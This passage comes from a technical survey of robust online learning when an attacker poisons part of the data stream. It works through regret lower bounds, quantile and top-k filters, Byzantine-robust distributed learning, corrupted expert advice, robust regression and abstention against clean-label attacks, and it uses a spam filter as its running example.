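Every bound on clean regret so far contains a term proportional to $k$. If an attacker poisons a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the stream, $k=\varepsilon T$, and this term adds a constant error per round however long the stream is. With $D=2$, $G=1$ and $\varepsilon=10\%$, OGD's bound of $DG\sqrt{T}+kDG$ comes to 0.22 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.202 after a million.

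No algorithm can remove this error in general, because poison can make two different clean distributions look the same. Clean regret can grow more slowly than $T$ only under extra assumptions about the data or the attacker.

### Why clean regret must grow with k

Van Erven and colleagues prove this with coin flips. Let the allowed weights be $[-D/2, D/2]$ and let each loss be $f_t(w)=G\xi_t w$, where a fair coin sets $\xi_t$ to 1 or $-1$. The adversary flips one more coin, $\zeta$, and keeps the result secret. A round is poisoned if it is among the first $k$ and $\xi_t\neq\zeta$. All other rounds are clean. The comparator is $u=-\zeta D/2$, which minimises the loss when $\xi_t=\zeta$.

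1. The learner picks $w_t$ before it sees $\xi_t$, and nothing it ever sees depends on $\zeta$. Its expected loss on the clean rounds is therefore zero.
2. The comparator has a loss of $-DG/2$ on each clean round among the first $k$. There are $k/2$ of these on average, so they contribute $-DGk/4$. In later rounds the slopes have no relation to $\zeta$, and the comparator's expected loss is zero.
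3. The expected clean regret is the difference, $DGk/4$.

Since this is an average over all the flips, at least one choice of losses and clean rounds gives a regret of $DGk/4$ or more. For the one-word filter, this bound is 50 when $k=100$ and 500 when $k=1{,}000$. The filter receives about as many "prize" messages labelled spam as labelled valid. One set of labels is true and the other false, but nothing in the stream indicates which.

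On average, only half of the first $k$ rounds are poisoned, so each poisoned example adds $DG/2$ to the learner's regret. Plain OGD guarantees an increase of at most $DG$ per poisoned example if the poisoned gradients have norm at most $G$, so a better algorithm could at most halve that bound.

The losses in this proof are independent draws from one distribution, so randomness in the stream as a whole does not help the learner. Curvature doesn't help either. For $\mu$-strongly convex losses, van Erven and colleagues prove a lower bound of

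$$\frac{G^2k}{16\mu}.$$

Suppose a learner estimates a temperature between $-1$ and 1, and its loss is the squared error. In the first $k$ rounds, each reading is 1 or $-1$ at random, and only those equal to $\zeta$, which is either 1 or $-1$, are genuine. Every later reading is $\zeta$. The comparator $u=\zeta$ has no loss on the genuine readings. The learner's best guess in the first $k$ rounds is 0, which gives a loss of 1 on each genuine reading, or $k/2$ in total on average. With $k=100$ that is 50, more than the logarithmic regret bound of 41 for 10,000 rounds without poison.

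The rate that Barik and colleagues prove for LEARN is also linear in $k$, so its dependence on $k$ is the best possible. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026) studies a learner that infers an expert's goals from the expert's choices, a problem where regret without corruption stays bounded as $T$ grows. With $d$ unknown quantities and total corruption $C$, the learner's regret on the legitimate rounds is of order $d+C$ for every $T$, and the linear dependence on $C$ is again optimal.

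### The bound for random contamination

The proofs above let the adversary decide which rounds are poisoned. For the milder setting where poison arrives at random with probability $\varepsilon$, van Erven and colleagues combine the top-k filter with online-to-batch conversion and show that, for $\varepsilon\le 1/2$, the averaged model's excess risk on clean data is at most

$$12DG\varepsilon+\frac{2DG\bigl(5\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}+2\bigr)}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{2DG\bigl(\ln(2/\delta)+10\bigr)}{T}$$

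with probability $1-\delta$. The number of poisoned examples is now random, so the filter needs a $k$ somewhat above $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, $T=10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, it uses $k=129$.

Only the first term remains as $T$ grows. It is $0.12DG$ at $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $1.2DG$ at $\varepsilon=10\%$. The losses of two allowed models on a clean example never differ by more than $DG$, so the bound gives no information once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1/12$, or about 8%. The other terms matter more on short streams. For the one-word filter with 1% poison, the first term is 0.24, and the others add 0.63 after 10,000 messages and 0.06 after a million.

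Much of the factor of 12 comes from simplifications in the proof. The last step replaces $6DG\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ with $12DG\varepsilon$, using $\varepsilon\le1/2$. An earlier step replaces $\sqrt{k}$ with $k$, which loses the fact that $\sqrt{k}/T$ vanishes as the stream grows. Without these two simplifications, the term that remains as the stream grows is $4DG\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is below $DG$ when $\varepsilon$ is below 20%.

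### Two streams that look the same

Some lasting error is unavoidable even when the poison arrives at random. In van Erven and colleagues' example, the loss is again $\xi w$ on the set $[-D/2,D/2]$. The stream that the learner sees has $\xi=G$ with probability $\varepsilon$, $\xi=-G$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and $\xi=0$ otherwise. Two explanations fit it equally well:

- The examples with $\xi=G$ are poison. Clean examples then have an average slope of $-G\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the best weight is $D/2$.
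- The examples with $\xi=-G$ are poison. The average clean slope is then $G\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the best weight is $-D/2$.

A learner that outputs $w$ has an excess risk of $\frac{G\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\left(\frac D2-w\right)$ if the first explanation is true and $\frac{G\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\left(\frac D2+w\right)$ if the second is. These add up to $DG\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ whatever $w$ is, so the larger is at least

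$$\frac{DG\varepsilon}{2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Van Erven and colleagues state a lower bound of $DG\varepsilon$ on the excess risk, in both the preprint and the published version. This bound is too high for any $\varepsilon$ below $1/2$, because the weight $w=0$ achieves the smaller value under both explanations. The error does not affect their conclusion that the excess risk can't fall to zero.

The table compares the parts of the bounds that do not shrink as $T$ grows. The row for a learner that knows $G$ comes from the earlier bound $DG\sqrt{T}+kDG$ and concerns the expected excess risk.

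| Bound | Lasting term | At $\varepsilon=1\%$ | At $\varepsilon=10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k filter, as stated | $12DG\varepsilon$ | $0.12DG$ | $1.2DG$ |
| Top-k filter, without the simplifications | $4DG\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ | $0.040DG$ | $0.44DG$ |
| Learner that knows $G$ | $DG\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ | $0.010DG$ | $0.11DG$ |
| Floor for any learner | $DG\varepsilon/(2(1-\varepsilon))$ | $0.005DG$ | $0.056DG$ |

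The error behind a floor of $0.005DG$ is concentrated on a few messages. Suppose 1% of the stream is spam containing "prize", another 1% is valid mail containing "prize", and one of these groups is fake. The one-word filter can do no better than leave the weight at 0. Its excess risk is then 0.01 per message averaged over all clean mail, but on the genuine messages that contain "prize" it does no better than a filter that has learned nothing. An attacker who controls 1% of the stream can do this to any word that appears in about 1% of the mail.

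### The floor in other problems

The same argument works whenever poisoned examples can make two clean distributions indistinguishable, which is possible if no event's probability differs between them by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The floor therefore depends on how much the best models for two such distributions can differ.

In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) apply this to online linear regression, where the learner predicts a number and each clean response equals a linear function of the input plus noise. They measure the squared distance between the prediction and the noiseless response. In the simplest case the input never changes, so the learner is estimating an average. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, 1% of poison can make two true values $0.025\sigma$ apart indistinguishable, so any estimate is wrong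 by at least $0.0127\sigma$ for one of them. With 10% of poison, the error is at least $0.14\sigma$. The squared error per round is therefore at least of order $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, and the total grows linearly with $T$.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm comes within a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ of this floor for any $\varepsilon$ below $1/2$, but only if the attacker changes responses in randomly chosen rounds and leaves the inputs alone. At $\varepsilon=1/2$, half the responses could follow one linear rule and half another, and the learner couldn't tell which was genuine.

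A slightly stronger attacker can do far more damage. Suppose the input is 1 in a share $\varepsilon$ of the rounds and 0 in the rest, and the true coefficient is either $R$ or $-R$. An attacker who can choose which responses to change can replace every response that depends on the coefficient. The learner's best guess is then 0, and its squared error averages $\varepsilon R^2$ per round. For $R=100$, $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, this average is 100, compared with a lower bound of about 0.00016 for the weaker attacker. An attacker who can only act in random rounds, but can also change the inputs, can force an error of the same order as $\varepsilon R^2$ by fabricating informative examples with the wrong sign.

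A much weaker attacker causes no lasting error. *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the l1 loss* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2020) assumes normally distributed inputs and an attacker who adds arbitrary amounts to a share $\varepsilon$ of the responses without looking at the data. Gradient descent on the absolute error then converges to the true coefficients, with an error of order $1/((1-\varepsilon)^2T)$ up to logarithmic factors. If half of the responses are false, the learner needs about four times as many examples as it would if none were. However, few real attackers would ignore the messages they are mislabelling.

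The floor is higher if clean gradients have no fixed limit on their size. Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, assume only that the variance of the clean gradients is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The attacker sees the complete dataset and replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of it. The excess risk is then at least of order $D\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This fits the earlier floor, because a variance of $\sigma^2$ allows a share $\varepsilon$ of the gradients to have size $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$, and substituting that size for $G$ turns $DG\varepsilon$ into $D\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1\%$, the new floor has a factor of 0.1 where the earlier one had 0.01. Their algorithm matches the new floor once the number of examples reaches about $d/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms, where $d$ is the number of weights. For a filter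 with 10,000 words and 1% poison, that is about a million messages.

### When size identifies the outliers

A learner can tolerate a fixed share of outliers if it can recognise them by their size. Van Erven and colleagues assume that the gradients are independent draws from one distribution and do not depend on the learner's model. A gradient is an outlier if its norm exceeds the $p$-quantile $G_p$, the value that a share $p of gradient norms do not exceed. With $p=0.9$, about 1,000 of 10,000 gradients are outliers. The learner knows $p$ but not $G_p$.

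Their quantile filter estimates $G_p$ from past gradients and deliberately aims low. In round $t$ it passes a gradient to the base learner only if its norm is at most the $(p-m_t)$-quantile of the earlier norms, where

$$m_t=\sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)\ln T}{t}}+\frac{2\ln T}{3t}.$$

For $p=0.9$ and $T=10{,}000$, the margin $m_t$ is about 0.24 after 100 rounds, so the filter skips roughly a third of the gradients. By the end of the stream the margin is 0.019 and the filter skips about 12%.

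The expected clean regret has three parts. With high probability the threshold never exceeds $G_p$, so the base learner receives no outliers and its ordinary regret bound applies. The filter also skips some clean gradients, each of which costs at most $DG_p$. The chance of skipping one in round $t$ is typically about $m_t$, and with high probability it is at most $2m_t$ plus a term of order $(\ln T)/t$. Since $m_t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, these chances add up to at most order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. Finally, the threshold estimates fail with probability at most $2/T$, and a failure costs at most $DG_pT$, which adds at most $2DG_p$ in expectation. With OGD as the base learner, the total is at most

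$$DG_p\left(\sqrt{2pT}+4\sqrt{2p(1-p)T\ln T}+\tfrac{13}{3}(\ln T)^2+3\right).$$

For $D=2$, $G_p=1$ and $p=0.9$, this bound is about 2,040 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.23 per clean round. After a million rounds it is 0.019 per clean round, well below the floor of 0.11 that applies when 10% of the examples are poisoned arbitrarily. The top-k filter with $k=1{,}000$ has a bound of 8,530 after 10,000 rounds, and its bound per round does not approach zero.

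This does not contradict the floor. In the two-stream example, the poisoned and clean gradients have the same size, so a rule based on size can't classify only one group as outliers. The definition of an outlier used here removes that ambiguity.

The hinge-loss gradient depends on the model, so the result does not apply directly to the spam filter. Van Erven and colleagues give a second version that screens messages by the length of $x$. The lengths must be drawn independently, but the labels can be arbitrary. If 10% of the stream consists of dictionary emails that arrive at random and are longer than any genuine message, this filter separates them with $p=0.9$. But if a spammer falsely reports messages of ordinary length, the bound offers no protection against the mislabelling, because those messages count as clean and the comparator's loss is also computed from the false labels.

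The quantile filter works better on accurate data with occasional extreme values than against an attacker who can adjust the length of each message. In one of van Erven and colleagues' examples, the inputs vary so widely that the gradients have infinite variance, and the standard theory of gradient descent does not apply. If $p$ approaches 1 as the stream grows, the filtered learner still reaches the lowest risk on the whole distribution, including the extreme values. But if the chance of an input above $x$ falls like $x^{-1.5}$, the excess risk falls only like $T^{-1/6}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as much data. Van Erven and colleagues leave open whether any learner can tolerate a fixed share of outliers when the data are not drawn independently.

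### Learners spread over many machines

Independent draws also help when many machines train one model and some are malicious. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, study a server that sends its model to $n$ machines each round. Each honest machine takes a gradient step on its own loss and returns the result. Malicious machines, which the literature calls Byzantine, can return anything. The server combines the results with a rule such as the median, which limits the influence of extreme values. Regret is computed from the average loss of the honest machines.

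Regret can grow linearly even when fewer than half of the machines are malicious. In Dong and colleagues' example, two honest machines have losses $\frac12(w-1)^2$ and $\frac12(w+1)^2$ in every round, and a third machine is malicious. The best model for the honest pair is $w=0$. Suppose the server starts at $w=1$. The first honest machine is already at its optimum and returns 1, while the second returns a lower value. If the malicious machine also returns 1, the median is 1 and the server stays at $w=1$ in every round. Its average loss on the honest machines is then 1 per round, compared with $\frac12$ at $w=0$, so the regret is $T/2$.

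Another combining rule would not solve the problem. Suppose two machines behave as if their best model were 1 and a third as if its best model were $-1$. The honest optimum is 0 if one of the first two is malicious, and 1 if the third is. The server can't distinguish these cases, and its best compromise, $w=\frac12$, has an excess loss of $\frac18$ in both.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove a general version of this for training on fixed datasets. They let the honest machines' gradients differ from their mean by an average squared distance of at most $H^2+B^2\|\nabla\|^2$, where $\nabla$ is that mean. If $b$ of the $n$ machines are malicious and the honest loss is $\mu$-strongly convex, no algorithm can guarantee an error below

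$$\frac{H^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{b}{n-(2+B^2)b}.$$

With $n=3$, $b=1$, $\mu=H=1$ and $B=0$, this is the $\frac18$ found above. The formula also shows that a server can withstand a smaller share of malicious machines when the honest ones disagree more. No guarantee is possible once that share reaches $1/(2+B^2)$, which is one half for $B=0$ but only one fifth for $B^2=3$.

Dong and colleagues obtain sublinear regret by assuming that all honest losses are drawn independently from one distribution and that their expected loss is strongly convex. Each honest machine also uses momentum, stepping along a running average of its past gradients instead of the latest one. Over time these averages approach the same value on every honest machine, so the honest machines' messages become more alike and a malicious machine can shift the median less. The expected regret is then of order $\sqrt T$ with a suitable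 fixed step size, and of order $\log T$ with shrinking steps, for any malicious share below one half.

This method needs both ingredients. Momentum also fails on the example with losses $\frac12(w-1)^2$ and $\frac12(w+1)^2$, because the honest machines' messages never come to agree. If each honest machine instead draws one of these two losses at random in every round but uses no momentum, the malicious machine can always match the higher honest message. The median is then the higher value three-quarters of the time, which keeps the expected model at $\frac12$ and makes the regret at least $T/8$.

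Dong and colleagues got results consistent with this in linear regression experiments with 30 machines, five of them malicious. When all the machines had similar data and the malicious ones reversed the sign of their messages, regret grew roughly linearly without momentum and sublinearly with it. Momentum sometimes increased regret when the machines had different data.

The server can do better than a learner facing a single anonymous stream because each message can be traced to a particular machine, and honest machines stay honest throughout. Averaging each machine's messages over time therefore removes the noise from honest machines without mixing in poison. A mail provider could in principle do the same by grouping spam reports by account, but the sublinear regret guarantee would hold only if honest users received similar mail.

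If users' mail differs a lot, robust combining rules can even make learning worse. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers machines that follow the protocol but train on false labels, as when hackers mark spam as valid in an organisation's email system. False labels can move a machine's gradient only a limited distance, while a robust rule may discard honest machines because their data are unusual. Peng and colleagues prove that when the honest data differ enough, a plain average has a learning error of the best possible order, whatever share of the machines has false labels.

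## Which assumptions about the clean data allow better guarantees?

If the clean data can be anything, no learner can do much better than the bound $DG\sqrt{T}+kDG$. The quantile filter in the previous section avoids this limit if outliers are unusually large. Assumptions about the clean data or the labels can also improve the guarantee. If one option is clearly better than the others on average, the $\sqrt{T}$ term disappears, though the poison still adds regret. If clean responses follow a linear rule, the damage can depend on their noise level rather than their range. And if every injected example has a correct label, a learner that may abstain can withstand any number of them.

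### One expert is clearly better

Suppose a mail provider has ten ready-made spam filters and wants to do nearly as well as the best of them. In each round, the learner assigns a probability to each filter, then finds out whether each one classified the message correctly. A filter's loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and the learner's loss is the average of the filters' losses, weighted by its probabilities. This problem, prediction with expert advice, is a case of online convex optimisation, because the possible lists of probabilities form a convex set and the learner's loss is linear in the probabilities.

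The standard algorithm is Hedge. If $L_{t,i}$ is the total loss of expert $i$ before round $t$, Hedge gives that expert the probability

$$p_{t,i}=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{t,j}}}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, a filter that makes 10 more mistakes than another gets 37% of the other's probability, and one that makes 50 more gets less than 1%. For $N$ experts and arbitrary losses, Hedge with suitably decreasing step sizes has regret of at most about $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, which is 215 for ten filters and 10,000 messages. The bound for OGD on the same problem is $\sqrt{2NT}$, or 447.

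Suppose the true losses are independent draws from one distribution, and the best expert's average loss is lower than every other expert's by at least a gap $\Delta$. An attacker changes the losses that the learner sees. The corruption level $C$ is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any expert's loss in that round. Flipping the label of one message adds 1 to $C$, because it makes every correct filter wrong and vice versa.

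*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) proves that Hedge's expected regret on the true losses is then of order $\log N/\Delta+C$, however long the stream is. The proof is short if the learner knows $\Delta$. Let $R$ be this regret, and let $Q$ be the expected total probability, over all rounds, that the learner puts on experts other than the best one.

1. Probability on a wrong expert costs at least $\Delta$ per unit, so $R\ge\Delta Q$.
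2. On the losses it sees, Hedge with a fixed step size has regret of at most $\ln N/\eta$ plus $\eta$ times a sum of squares. Each square is the difference between an expert's loss and the best expert's loss, weighted by the expert's probability. The differences are at most 1, and zero for the best expert, so the bound is at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta Q$.
3. Replacing the observed losses with the true ones changes the regret by at most $2C$. Therefore $R\le\ln N/\eta+\eta Q+2C$.
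4. Step 1 gives $Q\le R/\Delta$. Substituting this, with $\eta=\Delta/2$, gives
$$R\le\frac{2\ln N}{\Delta}+\frac{R}{2}+2C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R\le\frac{4\ln N}{\Delta}+4C.$$

This is a self-bounding argument, because the regret appears in its own upper bound. Regret can be high only if the learner puts a lot of probability on wrong experts, but the upper bound grows too slowly with that probability to allow high regret. Kamijima and Ito's analysis of Maler works the same way, with curvature in place of the gap. Amir and colleagues also show that Hedge achieves a regret bound of the same order without knowing $\Delta$ or $C$, using step sizes of $\sqrt{\ln N/t}$.

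### True losses or corrupted losses

Regret on the true losses has to grow in proportion to $C$. In Amir and colleagues' example, one of two experts is always right and the other always wrong, and a coin flip decides which is which. For the first $C$ rounds, the attacker shows a loss of zero for both. The learner can only guess which expert is right, so its expected regret over those rounds is at least $C/2$.

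If we count the losses as the learner sees them, the same attack causes no regret in those rounds, since both experts have a loss of zero. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, uses this second definition and proves a regret of order

$$\frac{\log N}{\Delta}+\sqrt{\frac{C\log N}{\Delta}}.$$

The argument is again self-bounding. Let $S$ be the expected regret on the observed losses. Corruption can lower it by at most $2C$, so $S\ge\Delta Q-2C$. For the upper bound, Ito uses a version of Hedge that adapts its step size to how much the experts' losses differ. Its regret is at most $4\sqrt{Q\ln N}+2\ln N+\frac12$. Combining the two bounds gives

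$$S\le4\sqrt{\frac{(S+2C)\ln N}{\Delta}}+2\ln N+\tfrac12.$$

The corruption now appears only under the square root. Solving for $S$ gives the stated order, and the learner doesn't need to know $\Delta$ or $C$.

For a numerical case, suppose the best of the ten filters misclassifies 5% of a million messages and the others at least 25%, so $\Delta=0.2$. An attacker flips 1,000 labels, so $C=1{,}000$. Ito's explicit bound, with $C$ defined as above, is

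$$\frac{16\ln N}{\Delta}+4\sqrt{\frac{(3\ln N+2C)\ln N}{\Delta}}+3\ln N\approx800.$$

| Assumption | Regret bound, observed losses | Regret bound, true losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,150 | 4,150 |
| Gap of 0.2 | 800 | 2,800 |

The last column adds $2C=2{,}000$ to the one before it. The total is still below the 4,050 from Amir and colleagues' formula for a known gap, so Ito's result is useful under either definition. Without corruption, the bound that uses the gap would be about 230. It does not grow with $T$, but on a stream of only 10,000 messages it is larger than the general bound of 215.

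The right definition of regret depends on what the attacker has changed. If they have broken into one of the filters and altered its output, the provider suffers the resulting mistakes, so the observed losses are the relevant ones. If they have only falsified the feedback, the relevant losses are those on the true labels. Amir and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system with some malicious users, where the goal is to serve the others well. Most data poisoning is of this second kind, for which the $\sqrt{C}$ bound does not remove the linear dependence on $C$.

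No algorithm can improve on the order of Ito's bound in general. In the hard case, the attacker shrinks the best expert's advantage from $\Delta$ to $\sqrt{\Delta\log N/C}$ for the first $C/\Delta$ rounds. With the numbers above, the advantage falls from 0.2 to about 0.02 for 5,000 messages, which is about as long as a learner needs to detect an advantage that small. Until then, the learner's regret keeps growing because it can't reliably tell which expert is best. When the learner sees only the loss of the expert it picked, Ito proves a higher lower bound, of order $N/\Delta+\sqrt{CN/\Delta}$ on long streams.

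### A detail of the step size

Hedge with shrinking steps multiplies each expert's total past loss by the current step size. A variant from online mirror descent, the family of algorithms that includes OGD, multiplies each loss by the step size in force when that loss arrived. The two are identical if the step size is fixed, and Amir and colleagues show that both do well on uncorrupted data with a gap. But with shrinking steps, the variant permanently gives early losses more weight than later ones.

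Suppose two experts have a gap of 0.2, and for the first 1,000 rounds the attacker makes the better one look always wrong and the other always right. The better expert then needs about 5,000 further rounds to catch up under Hedge and about 35,000 under the variant, because the variant gives later evidence less weight. Regret grows by at most 0.2 in each of these rounds, so the delay adds about 1,000 to Hedge's regret and about 7,000 to the variant's. Amir and colleagues prove that, for large $C$, the variant's regret can be of order $C/\Delta$ instead of $C$. In their simulations, the variant beat Hedge when there was no corruption but did much worse when there was.

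In *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2022) extend the square-root dependence to general convex losses. They study a stochastically extended adversary, who picks a new probability distribution for the data in every round. If the data are independent but corrupted, the expected losses are smooth, and the gradients have variance at most $\sigma^2$, their regret is of order $D\sigma\sqrt{T}+D\sqrt{GC}$, where $C$ is the total change to the gradients. They too measure regret on the corrupted losses, so a bound on the true losses needs an extra $DC$.

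### Clean responses follow a linear rule

In the online linear regression problem from the previous section, each clean response is $\langle w^*,x_t\rangle$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an attacker replaces responses in random rounds. If inputs have length at most 1 and $w^*$ has length at most $R$, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues has a total squared error of at most order

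$$\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)\,\sigma^2T$$

plus a term that grows more slowly than $T$. An adversary may choose each input after seeing everything that has happened so far.

The main term does not contain $R$, the limit on how far the responses range, whereas the error of least squares can grow with that range. Suppose the input never changes, the true response is 100, the noise has $\sigma=1$, and the attacker replaces 1% of the responses with $-100$. Least squares returns the average, which is off by 2, so its squared error is 4 per round. The main term is about 0.0005 per round, up to a constant factor. But the slower term depends on $R$ and on the number of weights, so the advantage may appear only on a long stream.

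Regression with outliers usually uses a loss that grows more slowly than the square, such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. This limits the influence of any single example on the model. Chen and colleagues prove that such losses are not enough when the inputs are uneven. They construct data on which minimising any convex function of the prediction errors leaves a squared error of at least order $\varepsilon^3R\sigma$ per example.

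An example with absolute error shows why. Suppose $\sigma=1$, $R=1{,}000$, and the model has a single weight whose true value is 0. One input in 20,000 is $-1$ and all the others are 0.001. The attacker replaces 10% of the responses to the common inputs with enormous numbers.

Under absolute error, an example's pull on the weight equals the size of its input, however large its error is. Averaged over all examples, the fakes' upward pull is $0.1\times0.001=0.0001$. The rare inputs' downward pull is at most $1/20{,}000=0.00005$, half as much. The genuine common examples supply the rest of the downward pull, but only once the weight is far from 0, because their inputs are so small. The pulls balance when the weight is about 70.

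That hardly affects predictions at the common inputs, which are off by 0.07. Predictions at the rare inputs are off by 70, a squared error of about 4,900, which averages to 0.24 over all examples. The corresponding figure for Chen and colleagues' main term is 0.023. With a squared loss, the rare inputs would have more influence as their error grew, but so would the fake examples.

The problem arises only when the responses range very widely. The lower bound $\varepsilon^3R\sigma$ exceeds the unavoidable error of order $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ only if the range $R$ is greater than $\sigma/\varepsilon$. If 1% of the data is poisoned, $R$ has to be more than a hundred times the noise level $\sigma$.

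### Reweighting the examples

Chen and colleagues' method gives each example a weight $a_t$ between 0 and 1, separate from the model's own weights. On a fixed dataset, it alternates between two steps:

1. With the model fixed, choose the example weights that minimise the weighted squared error. They must add up to nearly the number of examples, so the method can discard only a share of order $\varepsilon$.
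2. With the example weights fixed, fit the model by weighted least squares.

Without further restrictions, the first step could discard the rare inputs, because they have the largest errors under a bad model. A constraint on the example weights prevents this:

$$\sum_t a_t\,x_tx_t^\top\succeq(1-\varepsilon)\sum_t x_tx_t^\top-\text{a small term}.$$

It requires the retained examples to account for nearly all of the inputs' total squared size in every direction. In the one-weight example, the rare inputs make up 98% of that total, so with $\varepsilon=10\%$ the method can discard only about a tenth of these inputs. The squared errors of the rest pull the model back towards 0.

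The constraint is safe to impose because the fakes arrive in random rounds, which makes the genuine examples a random sample of the whole dataset. They therefore satisfy the constraint with high probability. The stronger attacker from the previous section chooses the rounds, so the constraint would force the method to keep false responses to the rare inputs.

The combined problem is not convex, so alternating between the steps may not find the best solution. Chen and colleagues prove that any point where the method stops is good enough, provided that $\varepsilon$ is not too large. This can fail when $\varepsilon$ is one third. If the fakes follow a linear rule of their own, the method can settle on that rule, keep all the fakes and half of the genuine examples, and discard the rest. For $\varepsilon$ between a third and a half, they use a convex relaxation called sum-of-squares programming,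 which needs more computation.

The online learner keeps its model fixed while collecting a batch of examples, then compares the model with a reweighted fit to that batch. It updates only if the two give clearly different predictions on the batch's inputs. One version makes these updates with OGD, so the ordinary regret bound limits their number. The loss in each update is the squared disagreement with the reweighted fit, which is large for the current model whenever an update occurs and small for $w^*$. If the current model's loss always exceeds that of $w^*$ by at least $\gamma$, then $V$ updates produce a regret of at least $\gamma V$. OGD's regret over $V$ updates is at most $DG\sqrt{V}$, so $V\le(DG/\gamma)^2$. After that many updates, the learner's predictions stay accurate.

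### Injected examples with correct labels

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who can inject any number of examples, but only with correct labels. The genuine inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and the correct label for every example, including injected ones, is given by a fixed function from a known class. In each round the learner predicts a label or abstains, then sees the correct label. Its error is the number of wrong predictions on all examples plus the number of abstentions on genuine ones. The learner never finds out which examples were injected.

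Suppose each message has a score between 0 and 1 and is spam if its score is at or above an unknown threshold. A learner that has to label every message can be wrong in every round, because the attacker can send a message whose score lies between the highest known valid score and the lowest known spam score. Either label is then consistent with some threshold.

If the learner abstains on every score in that interval, it never makes a mistake, and it rarely abstains on genuine messages. Among the first $n$ genuine messages, only the nearest one on each side of the threshold would fall in the interval left by the others. Each message is equally likely to be the latest, so the chance of abstaining on the $n$-th is at most $2/n$. Over 10,000 genuine messages, this adds up to at most about 20 expected abstentions. Injected messages can only narrow the interval, since their labels are correct.

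Answering only when certain doesn't work for richer classes. If the spam scores form an interval instead, and every message so far has been valid, any new score could lie in a tiny interval of spam that the learner has not yet seen, so the learner would have to abstain every time.

Goel and colleagues' learner therefore accepts some mistakes, as long as it learns enough from each one. It has to know the distribution of the genuine inputs. A class of functions shatters a set of $k$ inputs if it can label them in all $2^k$ ways, and the largest such $k$ is the class's VC dimension $d$, which is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. Let $\rho_k$ be the probability that the functions still consistent with the data shatter $k$ random genuine inputs. The learner starts at level $k=d$ and does the following:

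1. For a new input, it computes what $\rho_k$ would become if the label were 0 and if it were 1.
2. If both values are at least 60% of the current $\rho_k$, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.
3. Once $\rho_k$ has fallen to $T^{-k}$ or below, it moves down to level $k-1$. At level 0, it answers only when all consistent functions agree.

Every mistake reduces $\rho_k$ by at least 40%, so the learner can't make many at any level. For intervals and 10,000 rounds, it makes at most 37 mistakes at level 2 and 19 at level 1, however many examples the attacker injects.

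Abstentions on genuine inputs are rare for a different reason. If both labels leave $\rho_k$ at 60% or more of its current value, the two new values add up to at least $1.2\rho_k$, so with probability at least $0.2\rho_k$, $k$ random inputs can be shattered whichever label the new input has. Those inputs and the new one then form a shattered set of size $k+1$. The probability that a random new input meets this condition is at most $5\rho_{k+1}/\rho_k$, which the thresholds in step 3 keep to about $5/T$ per round. Over the whole stream, Goel and colleagues bound the expected number of abstentions on genuine examples by $6d$ and the number of mistakes by order $d^2\log T$. The same guarantees hold if the learner does not see the label after abstaining.

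The learner has to compute probabilities as small as $10^{-8}$ for intervals and 10,000 rounds. Goel and colleagues study how few errors are possible, not how to run the algorithm efficiently.

### When the distribution is unknown

A learner can't safely estimate $\rho_k$ from past examples, because the attacker may have injected most of them. For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues use a count that tolerates injections. The learner fixes a reference function in advance, such as "always valid". When a new input is uncertain, the learner supposes that the reference label is correct. Under that assumption, it counts how many earlier examples would each be uncertain given only the other examples that contradict the reference function. If the count is at least $\alpha$, it predicts the reference label. Otherwise it abstains.

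Each wrong prediction makes at least $\alpha$ examples stop being uncertain. The number of uncertain examples can rise by only one per round, so there are at most $T/\alpha$ mistakes. In any set of genuine examples, there are at most $\alpha$ on which injections could make the learner abstain. The chance of abstaining on the $n$-th genuine example is therefore at most $\alpha/n$, and the expected number of these abstentions is about $\alpha\log T$. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt{T/\log T}$ limits mistakes and expected abstentions to about $\sqrt{T\log T}$ each, or 303 each for 10,000 rounds.

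The first version of this algorithm computed the count for both labels and predicted the label with the larger count. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, shows that this fails even for thresholds. With "always valid" as the reference function, once more than $\alpha$ valid messages count as uncertain, the algorithm predicts "spam" for every uncertain score. Its mistakes don't reduce the count, so nothing limits how many it makes. Heinzler's correction was to predict only the reference label, and the current version of Goel and colleagues' paper includes it. Heinzler also repairs the proof that at most $\alpha$ genuine examples are open to attack.

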